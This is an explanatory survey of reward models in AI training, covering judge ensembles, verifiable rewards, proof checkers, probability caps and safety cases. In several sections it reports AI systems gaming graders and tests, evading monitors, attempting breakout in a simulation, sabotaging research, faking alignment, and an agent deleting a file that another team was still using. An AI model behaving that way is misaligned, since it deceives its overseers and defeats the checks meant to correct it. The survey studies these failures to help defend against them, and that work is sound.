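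Afrin and Shihab derived another bound that replaces the assumption about extreme errors with a known range of scores and a variance estimated from data. They applied it to school maths problems whose answers could be checked exactly. With 80 problems for the estimate, the allowance for sampling error was so large that the bound guaranteed nothing. A useful bound would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers.

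Another experiment tested every combination of five reward models on the maths problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. On 120 test problems, the average of all five models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for a single model. A perfect judge would have been right 37% of the time. None of the other combination rules clearly beat the plain average. The policy was small and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so these results are weak evidence about stronger policies.

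### Where independence could come from

Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models agree on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make less independent judges.

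Later studies express this loss as a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

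Adding more judges barely changes the result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured about 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges on similar tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data for online shops, measured about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel did outperform each of its members.

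Part of the correlation may come from the questions. If people are divided on an answer, several judges may depart from the majority view for good reasons. To account for this, Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed, but on the main dataset this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Forecasting questions avoid the problem because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

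Choosing judges carefully improves a panel more than adding judges does. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But to choose such a panel, a developer needs answers whose quality is already known. The result also applies to a fixed set of questions, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers.

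Reward models with different pretraining would still share the same preference labels. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, every model that learns well from their choices will prefer them too. Using separate groups of annotators would help with mistakes peculiar to one group, but not with a bias toward confident answers that most people share.

### When the judge and the policy share an ancestor

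A developer may build both the policy and the reward model from the same base model, the network before specialised training. If the base model has learned a false version of a tax rule, the policy may state it and the reward model may score it as correct. The reward model is then least likely to detect the errors the policy makes most often.

Suppose a policy and a judge both get the same 15% of a set of multiple-choice questions wrong, and the judge rewards any answer that matches its own. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the policy earns a reward for a wrong answer on 9% of the whole set. Kim and colleagues found that two closely related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. At that rate, the policy would be rewarded for a wrong answer on nearly 15% of the set. The judge would also penalise right answers to any question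 it got wrong, so training would teach the policy to make the judge's mistakes.

When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade others in this way, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges choosing between pairs of answers favoured their own model family in all four families tested. Neither study trained a policy on the judges' verdicts, so it remains uncertain how much using related models harms training.

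Malik and colleagues found that using a different base model for the judge can also make training worse. A developer could train with a related reward model and use unrelated judges to check the policy's outputs. Those judges would catch some of the shared mistakes, though the correlations between different companies' models suggest they would miss others.

### Merging weights, and what an ensemble costs

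An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much computation as a single model to score each answer. If each has 70 billion parameters, their weights alone take up 700 gigabytes. An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately takes far more computation to create, because someone has to train several language models from scratch.

Weight merging avoids having to run several reward models to score each response. In WARM, developers average the parameters of several reward models and use the resulting network. This differs from averaging their scores, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Merging generally works only if the models started from the same pretrained weights, since otherwise the same position in two networks may have unrelated functions. It is therefore mostly limited to models that differ only in fine-tuning, which made up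 the less diverse ensembles in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. A merged model also produces only one score, so developers cannot take the lowest of several scores or penalise disagreement.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares resource use for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Its own method copies parts of one model several times, trains the copies to specialise and then merges them.

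| Method | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | about 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Average of four reward models | about 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| Fu and Xue's merged model | about 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

A language-model judge compared policies trained with merged reward models to a policy trained on the average of four models. The policy from the best merged model won 22% of comparisons, lost 18% and tied the rest. The policy from another merged version did slightly worse than the one trained on the average. Merging thus gave similar results with a quarter of the scoring computation, but only with small and rather inaccurate reward models, which chose the better answer about 55% to 61% of the time.

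An ensemble also changes what a developer has to trust. If the reward is the lowest score any member gives, an answer can be overrated only if every member overrates it. No single member has to be right every time, but at least one has to be right about each answer the policy finds, and a member that is too strict can lower the reward for good answers. The trusted computing base now contains several large networks instead of one, and nobody can verify any of them.

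## Replacing the learned judge with a small checker

An ensemble enlarges the trusted computing base, which security engineers usually try to shrink. One standard method is to have an untrusted program produce both an answer and evidence for it, and to trust only a small program that checks the evidence. The untrusted program can be arbitrarily large and obscure, because a sound checker will reject any evidence for a wrong answer.

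### Checking a solver's certificate

Many security analyses rely on solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. An engineer might describe a network and an intruder's abilities as conditions, then use a solver to check whether any attack satisfies them all. If the solver finds an attack, anyone can follow its steps and confirm that it works. If the result is that no attack exists, there are no steps to check, and solvers have sometimes produced this result wrongly.

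Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, deals with this by accepting a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate, a list of small reasoning steps that another program can check. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be true or false, and four conditions must hold:

1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

The solver answers that this is impossible and gives two steps. In step 5, it concludes from conditions 1 and 2 that $x$ must be true. The checker tests this by supposing that $x$ is false. Condition 1 then requires $y$ to be true, which breaks condition 2, so $x$ must be true. In step 6, the solver concludes that the conditions contradict each other, citing step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since $x$ is true, condition 3 requires $y$ to be true, which breaks condition 4.

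The solver had to search for this argument, but the checker only follows the citations, which keeps it small enough to verify. The checker rejects the certificate if a step is faulty, so a bad solver can waste time but cannot get a false answer accepted.

AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for Philipp's checkers. For each certificate format, they wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that the checker accepts a certificate only if the solver's claim is true. For most formats, they also built a second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. A person reviews each specification, and the agents may not change it afterward. Nobody reviews the code or the proofs. Philipp assumes an agent may behave like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict, a position close to that of a policy in training. In an earlier project by other researchers,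 a model learned to get past a verifier by assuming something false, from which it could prove anything.

Users of the system must still trust:

- Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the compiler for the code it generates;
- the part of Verus that translates Rust programs, and the Rust compiler;
- a few programs that read the input files and print the verdicts;
- the human review of the specifications;
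- the tools that stop agents from changing a specification;
- the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software.

Like seL4's list of assumptions, this one is short enough to examine item by item, and doing so is worthwhile. When a test swapped the exit commands in an earlier version of one checker, the program printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It still passed its own verification, because the proof did not cover the printed verdict. In a later exercise with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules on agents had six gaps, which Philipp's team then fixed. Philipp also found faults that could make three existing proof checkers and five solvers accept or report false results.

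### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to training. A program takes the place of the reward model and typically gives a response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts this with preference tuning, where the judge is a learned model. Three kinds of program are common:

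- An answer matcher compares the policy's final answer with a stored one, as for a maths problem.
- A set of unit tests runs the policy's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones.

These programs avoid several of a reward model's problems. A reviewer can read them, and a programmer can correct the line that causes a fault. If a check measures quality exactly, selecting from more answers does not make it less accurate. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) quantifies this advantage for normally distributed scores. If a judge's scores correlate with true quality at $\rho$, the answer it selects has, on average, $\rho$ times the quality of the answer an exact check would select. In the earlier example with equal variances, $\rho$ is about 0.71, so the answer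 the reward model selected from 100 had an average quality of 1.77 instead of 2.5. To reach 2.5, the reward model would have to choose from about 3,000 answers.

Reddy and Karmakar also compared the two kinds of judge on tiny programs made of four arithmetic operations. The exact check ran each program on eight test cases and counted the correct results. The learned judge's only input was the sequence of operations. When each judge picked from 2,048 programs, the exact check's choice got 83% of the cases right on average, and the learned judge's choice got 10%. In a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs, the learned judge's results levelled off instead of falling, so the collapse does not always occur. Correlation also predicted the size of the loss poorly once scores were no longer normally distributed.

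The word "verifiable" can mean that people can inspect the program that gives the reward, or it can make the much stronger claim that the program tests what they wanted. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5) and (1, 3). A function that always returns the second number passes both tests. The test runner worked correctly, and a team could even have verified it, but somebody chose too few tests.

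Answer matching has a similar gap. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. Proof checking leaves the least room for error because the checker accepts only valid proofs, but someone has to translate the question into formal language. If they formalise Goldbach's conjecture and forget to require that the two numbers be prime, the policy can prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

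### When the tests are wrong

Such mistakes are common even in prominent test suites. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a language model repairs faults in real software, and tests check whether the repairs work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it had retired the benchmark because an internal audit had found tests that rejected correct solutions in 59.4% of the problems examined. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

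Buntz mainly discusses a study by Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who looked for tests that accept wrong solutions. They built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. It scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on another and 73% on the last. The team attributed these scores mainly to poor isolation between the agent and the system that graded it, a flaw that Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement was meant to prevent. Because the team designed the agent to cheat, its scores show how weak the benchmarks were but don't measure how often ordinary models exploit them.

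Both kinds of mistake matter more if developers train on such tasks, because tests that are too strict can teach a policy to cheat as effectively as tests that are too lax. Suppose a policy repairs a fault correctly in 30% of its attempts and tampers with the tests in 1%. If the tests accept correct repairs, the policy is rewarded 30 times as often for honest repairs as for tampering. If the tests reject correct repairs, only tampering is rewarded, so each round of training makes it more common even though the policy can repair the fault correctly.

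Developers can often repair an environment more easily than a reward model. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that its policies were earning rewards by recovering existing solutions that had been left accessible. It removed the copies and protected the test files from changes. Both are ordinary engineering repairs to a problem with an identifiable cause. Still, someone has to notice the problem first, and it doesn't show up in the reward. In one of Verma's training runs, a reward computed by a program rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

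Hidden tests are meant to catch a policy that has written code only for the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with other ways to detect cheating on programming problems. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly, whereas a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. A developer who adds such a judge to the training loop brings a learned component back into the trusted computing base, even for code.

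### What a policy learns from flawed environments

Training on flawed tests might teach a policy only a few tricks, or the general aim of getting reward. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model would search for weak points even in a checker that was new to it.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a study that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on the worst training environments they could find, many of them malformed or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many other graded tasks. It also tried to break out in a simulation of the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research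 group that evaluates AI systems, had found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

On tasks without a test or a grade, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. But Qi and colleagues could get it to do such things if they told it in the prompt that its work would be graded and put a visible grader in the environment. The cheating had spread from the training tasks to graded tasks in general, but not to everything the model did.

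An earlier Anthropic experiment had a more alarming result. According to Zvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage research and pretend to be aligned. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented these other behaviors, though it still learned to cheat. That experiment started from a model trained only to predict text, which may be one reason for the difference. Astral Codex Ten suggests another reason, that Hacker Opus may have treated exploiting a grader as a legitimate part of the exercise.

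The newer result is mildly reassuring about ordinary conversation but less so about safety evaluations, because they are themselves graded tasks. A model that behaves differently when it detects a grader may look worse in an evaluation than in use, or better if it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

Giving the policy a better character beforehand may not solve the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained an open model with 20 billion parameters to follow a set of rules or values, then trained it on coding tasks that it could exploit. The model was then evaluated on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating or writing special cases. The character training did not prevent the cheating.

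Developers therefore have to inspect the environments themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk environments paused until people could review them. Each environment has its own tests, files and permissions, so a developer who trains on thousands of them has thousands of small checkers to trust. Each one may be easy to read, but together they are a large body of code.

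### How often current models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers exploited scoring code on METR's tasks, although they could explain, when asked, that users would not want this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. These justifications help people who monitor that reasoning, but the other 28% of episodes had none.

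By December 2026, cheating rates differed enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps, and measured the share of runs in which each one cheated. The table gives the averages over 25 scenarios for eight of the models. The results for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the other results from the same test come from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

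| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan's test covers attacks on a scorer as well as agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

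The low rates are good evidence that developers can avoid cheating rates as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but they don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic did so by repairing environments, training against cheating or something else. An average over 25 scenarios can also be low despite a specific weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%.

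### Tasks without a checker

Nobody has a checker for much of what people want from a language model. A program can confirm that a letter has fewer than 200 words and that its quotations appear in the source, but not that it will help the person who receives it. A program can check part of honesty by comparing a statement with a stored fact, but it cannot tell whether a model has left out something that would have changed the reader's mind. Harm depends on who is asking and what they do next. Developers train a reward model in these cases because they have no complete specification.

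Scoring such tasks with a rubric still leaves the learned judge as a trusted component, because a language model determines which points an answer has earned. Rubrics can make these tasks look verifiable because an ordinary program can add up the points.

The two kinds of grader also seem to fail differently. As Astral Codex Ten understands his view, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automated graders, which a policy can hack, from graders that apply a rubric, which it can only flatter or massage. He thinks models recognise people as closer to the rubric kind, so they misbehave towards people more subtly. If so, replacing a learned judge with a program may remove some subtle faults but add cruder ones, which are easier to spot.

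A developer can combine the two by letting the learned score count only if an exact check passes:

$$R(x, y) = c(x, y)\, r(x, y), \qquad c(x, y) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

For a summary of a financial report, $c$ could be 1 if every figure in the summary also appears in the report. As long as $r$ is positive, a summary with an invented figure earns less than any summary that passes, however highly the reward model scores its style. Verma recommends gating a reward on correctness in this way when a policy has started to exploit a reward with several parts. The guarantee covers only the figures, so a summary that attributes the right profit to the wrong year would pass, and its reward would then depend only on the reward model.

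### Rewards settled by later measurement

Reddy and Karmakar propose to extend exact checking to claims about the world by waiting to see whether they come true. A policy would break its reasoning into definite claims, each with a probability, such as a 70% chance that a drug shrinks tumours in a planned trial. When the result arrives, a scoring rule would turn the probability and the outcome into a reward.

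The rule has to give honest probabilities the highest average score. One such rule gives $1 - (p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 70%, a policy that states 70% scores 0.79 on average, and one that exaggerates to 90% scores 0.75. A policy could still score high by predicting only near-certain events. Reddy and Karmakar report that in their experiments the method made claims more informative instead of vaguer.

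Most outcomes would arrive too late to guide each step of training, so a learned model, called a world model, would predict them and supply the reward in the meantime. Developers would train it only on outcomes as they came in, not on opinions of the answers. Reddy and Karmakar compare the kernel of a proof checker to a small trusted computing base. In their account, learned judges extend this base to new areas and must keep returning to it for correction. Between corrections, though, the world model acts as a reward model, and it is just as large a component to trust.

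Their experiments support correcting the reward model frequently. When they trained a policy against a fixed reward model for code, the policy's score from that model rose while the reward from running the code fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the reward model on the results of running 10% of the code, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. Retraining it on a language-model judge's verdicts, at the same cost, worked less well.

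The safeguard against drift is an alarm that should go off when the world model's predictions differ too much, on average, from the outcomes, so that developers can rely less on them. It failed its first test against a criterion that Reddy and Karmakar had set in advance. They also found that correcting a judge only on average does not improve its choice of answers and can make its worst mistakes worse. A rare answer that the world model greatly overrates, like the harmful answer that appeared once in 10,000 responses, might barely change the average.

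Reddy and Karmakar argue that reality is the one reward that a policy cannot game, only predict, but what a policy receives as its reward is a record of reality made by an instrument, database or program. In their experiments that record came from running code, and agents in other studies have cheated by interfering with this kind of test. A developer would have to protect every instrument that settles a claim, including those run by others in laboratories and hospitals.

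The method also requires claims that can be checked against an outcome. Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that nobody can yet translate a statement such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that a proof checker could verify, and that insisting on checkable claims may exclude sound intuitions. A forecast about a trial can replace part of that statement, but checking it means waiting for the trial. It is much harder to think of a measurement that would settle whether a letter of condolence was tactful.

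## Limiting how far training may follow the scores

A developer who wants tactful condolence letters has to use a learned judge, which will sometimes be wrong. The developer can still limit how much the judge's scores change the output. Some of these limits come with guarantees that hold for any reward model, even one an attacker built.

### A bound for best-of-n

Suppose the starting model gives a bad response to a prompt with probability $p$. Best-of-n can return a bad response only if at least one of its $n$ independent draws is bad, so

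$$P(\text{chosen response is bad}) \le 1 - (1-p)^n \le np.$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one draw is bad cannot exceed the sum of the individual draws' chances of being bad. If $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is 64, the bound is 6.4 in 100,000.

The proof uses no facts about the reward model. Even a malicious reward model that picked a bad response whenever it was given one would come very close to the bound but never exceed it. The bound also applies to every kind of bad response, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

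Estimating $p$ still requires someone to recognise bad responses, but the developer can estimate it by testing the starting model, which stays fixed. Three million random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million. That result would hold for any later reward model, as long as the prompts were of the same kind. After only 10,000 clean tests, as in the earlier example, best-of-64 could raise the limit on the failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to about 1.9%.

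### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general version called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with an agent told to make money on the stock market. If the agent's goal does not mention crashes, it has no reason to avoid causing one.

A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and takes the top fraction $q$, measured by their probability under the starting model. It then picks from that group at random, in proportion to the starting probabilities. In the closed form that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives, an output $x$ with starting probability $P(x)$ ends up with a probability $Q(x)$ of at most $P(x)/q$. If $c(x)$ is the cost of an output and is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

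$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

With $q = 1/64$, the expected cost can rise at most 64-fold, the same factor as with best-of-64.

A developer could approximate this quantilizer by drawing 6,400 responses, keeping the 100 with the highest scores and picking one of those at random. On average, $6{,}400p$ of the responses are bad. Even if all of them reached the top 100, the chance of picking one would average at most $64p$. Best-of-64 is the same procedure with 64 draws and a top group of one. Drawing 6,400 responses takes 100 times as many draws but gives a higher average score under the same limit. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-64 averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, while an exact quantilizer averages 2.51, the highest average possible under that limit.

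*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. Similarly, a developer can trust a class of outputs without trusting any particular output in it.

### What a KL budget allows

Best-of-n and quantilizers cap the factor by which any output's probability can rise. The KL divergence used in reinforcement learning instead averages the logarithm of that factor over the policy's outputs, so a few outputs can become far more likely while the average stays small.

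Suppose a policy raises the probability of a bad response from one in a million to one in ten and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 1.151 - 0.095 \approx 1.06 \text{ nats}.$$

A budget of 1.06 nats therefore permits a 100,000-fold increase. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula given earlier for the divergence of best-of-$n$ is an upper limit for every prompt. When $n$ is 64, that limit is about 3.17 nats, three times the 1.06-nat budget, yet best-of-64 keeps the much stronger guarantee.

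| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the bad response |
|---|---|
| No change from the starting model | 0.0001% |
| Best-of-64 (up to 3.17 nats) | 0.0064% |
| KL budget of 1.06 nats | 10% |
| KL budget of 3.17 nats | about 27% |

Under a KL budget, training cannot produce a response that the starting model can never give, and the rarer a response is at the start, the harder it is to make common. But this protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. To be sure that a response's probability stays below one in 1,000 under a budget of 1.06 nats, a developer would need it to start at roughly 1 in $10^{460}$.

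With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat instead of a fixed budget, raising the bad response's probability from one in a million to one in ten reduces the average reward by about 0.106 points. The average reward after the penalty still increases if the bad response scores more than about 1.06 points above the others.

### The price of a cap

The starting model must already be safe enough, because the cap only limits how much training can multiply its existing risk. If the model gives harmful advice in 1% of its responses to some kind of prompt, a malicious reward model could raise that to 47% using best-of-64. Even if the risk were one in a million, the starting model would produce about 100 bad responses in 100 million, and best-of-64 might return 6,400. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. Human demonstrations are one candidate, but they are expensive,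 and people make harmful choices too.

A cap on probability ratios also restricts rare brilliant answers as much as rare harmful ones. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that selection works only if the starting model gives high-reward responses often enough for some to appear in the sample. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 can raise its success rate to at most 0.64%. Reinforcement learning can make such a solution routine, which is a large part of its appeal.

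When a system makes several selections in a row, the factors multiply. Suppose an agent can cause serious damage only by taking three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The starting model takes all three once in a billion runs. If the agent chooses each step by best-of-64, that probability can rise by a factor of $64^3$, to about 2.6 in 10,000. Drawing 64 complete runs and picking one would keep the factor at 64, but the agent would have to carry out all 64 in simulation, because in the real world the 63 rejected runs would also have consequences.

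Text generation has the same problem. In blockwise best-of-n, the system picks each block of a response as the best of $n$ candidates. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to best-of-n on whole responses, with an $n$ about ten times smaller. But with $n = 6$ and ten blocks, a response can become up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, times as likely. A developer who looked only at reward and divergence would not notice that the cap had become almost meaningless.

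### Pessimistic scoring

Researchers working on language models have recently looked for limits that are stronger than a KL penalty but less rigid than a fixed cap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces KL divergence with $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the square of the relative change in each response's probability. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 5,000. If the response starts at one in a billion, the $\chi^2$ divergence rises to about 5 million, while the KL divergence rises only from 1.06 to 1.75 nats.

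The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\cdot \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of divergence and $\lambda(x)$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Under a KL penalty, it grows exponentially with the score. Suppose nearly all responses score 0, one very rare response scores 10, and both penalties have a price of 1. The rare response becomes 11 times as likely under the $\chi^2$ penalty and about 22,000 times as likely under the KL penalty.

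If the developer clips all scores to lie between 0 and $R$, no response can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely, whatever the reward model. This is because the threshold cannot fall below $-\beta$. If it did, every response would become more likely and the probabilities would sum to more than one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives an algorithm that approximates this policy by sampling. The algorithm sets $\beta$ separately from the number of samples, whereas in best-of-n, drawing more responses always loosens the cap.

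*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. It uses random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random parameters and a second is trained to predict the first's output on familiar examples. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar examples, so it can serve as a penalty. The paper tested the method on school maths problems with a weight between 0, which uses only the reward model's score, and 1, which uses only the penalty. With weights of about 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples $n$ increased, and it was higher than at either extreme for most values of $n$.

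The reward model's own features seemed essential for this. A comparison method without them gained little or nothing from extra samples and generally did no better than the reward model alone. The results are encouraging, but they come from maths problems with known answers and are not a guarantee. The familiarity detector is another learned network, and it may rate a common mistake as familiar.

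All of these methods select from a model whose parameters stay fixed. A developer could train the model to imitate the selected responses, so that it no longer needs 64 draws for each answer. But the trained model may generalise to responses that were never selected, and the proof of the cap does not cover those. Even if the imitation is perfect, repeating the process multiplies the cap each time, to a factor of about 17 million after four rounds of best-of-64.

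### Stopping early and checking again

For reinforcement learning, developers rely mostly on the procedure mentioned earlier of stopping early, collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model.

Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment that shows why repeated checking matters. Researchers trained a reward model alongside an agent, with people giving feedback throughout. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. A reward model that has worked for one policy may fail for the next, because the new policy can behave differently and exploit different mistakes in the reward model.

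Finding the right time to stop training takes many human judgements. Suppose people prefer the policy's response to the starting model's 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 780 judgements at each checkpoint. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints then overestimates its quality, just as choosing the highest-scoring answer does. If all 20 were equally good, the chosen checkpoint would appear about 3 percentage points better than it was, so the developer should have it judged again on new responses.

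These checks can reveal a decline in average quality, but several hundred judgements will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Stopping training early does not cap the probability of such a failure either, because one rare response can become much more likely even when the average change is small.

Fresh judgements can also serve as training data. Leike and colleagues argue that people who give feedback throughout training can spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model. But they can do so only after the policy has found the fault, which is acceptable for a badly written essay but not for an action with irreversible consequences. Constant feedback would also be too expensive, so Leike and colleagues would like the agent to help decide when to request it, for instance when its estimates are uncertain. A reward model that is confidently wrong would not trigger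 a request, so developers should also have people judge a random sample of responses and the highest-scoring ones.

When there is retraining between rounds, it matters which model each round's limit is measured against. If a developer measures divergence from the previous round's policy, the policy can drift any distance from the original model over many small steps. Measuring every round against the original model prevents this but leaves less room for improvement.

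Some developers add a monitor that reads the policy's responses and penalises those that look like cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works early in training may stop working later, because the penalty favours cheating that the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from flagged responses to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This stops the policy from gaining anything by evading the monitor in the flagged cases. In their experiments, the deletion could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

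### Safety cases for training

Someone also has to decide whether a training run may continue. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

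The following month, the company proposed to make such evidence a regular requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

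In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes the proposed procedure. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The developer also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

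Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would review the training data with both AI agents and people, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and hide the policy's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded the policy for its reasoning, it could learn to write whatever scored well, which would make the reasoning less useful to the people and programs that monitor it.

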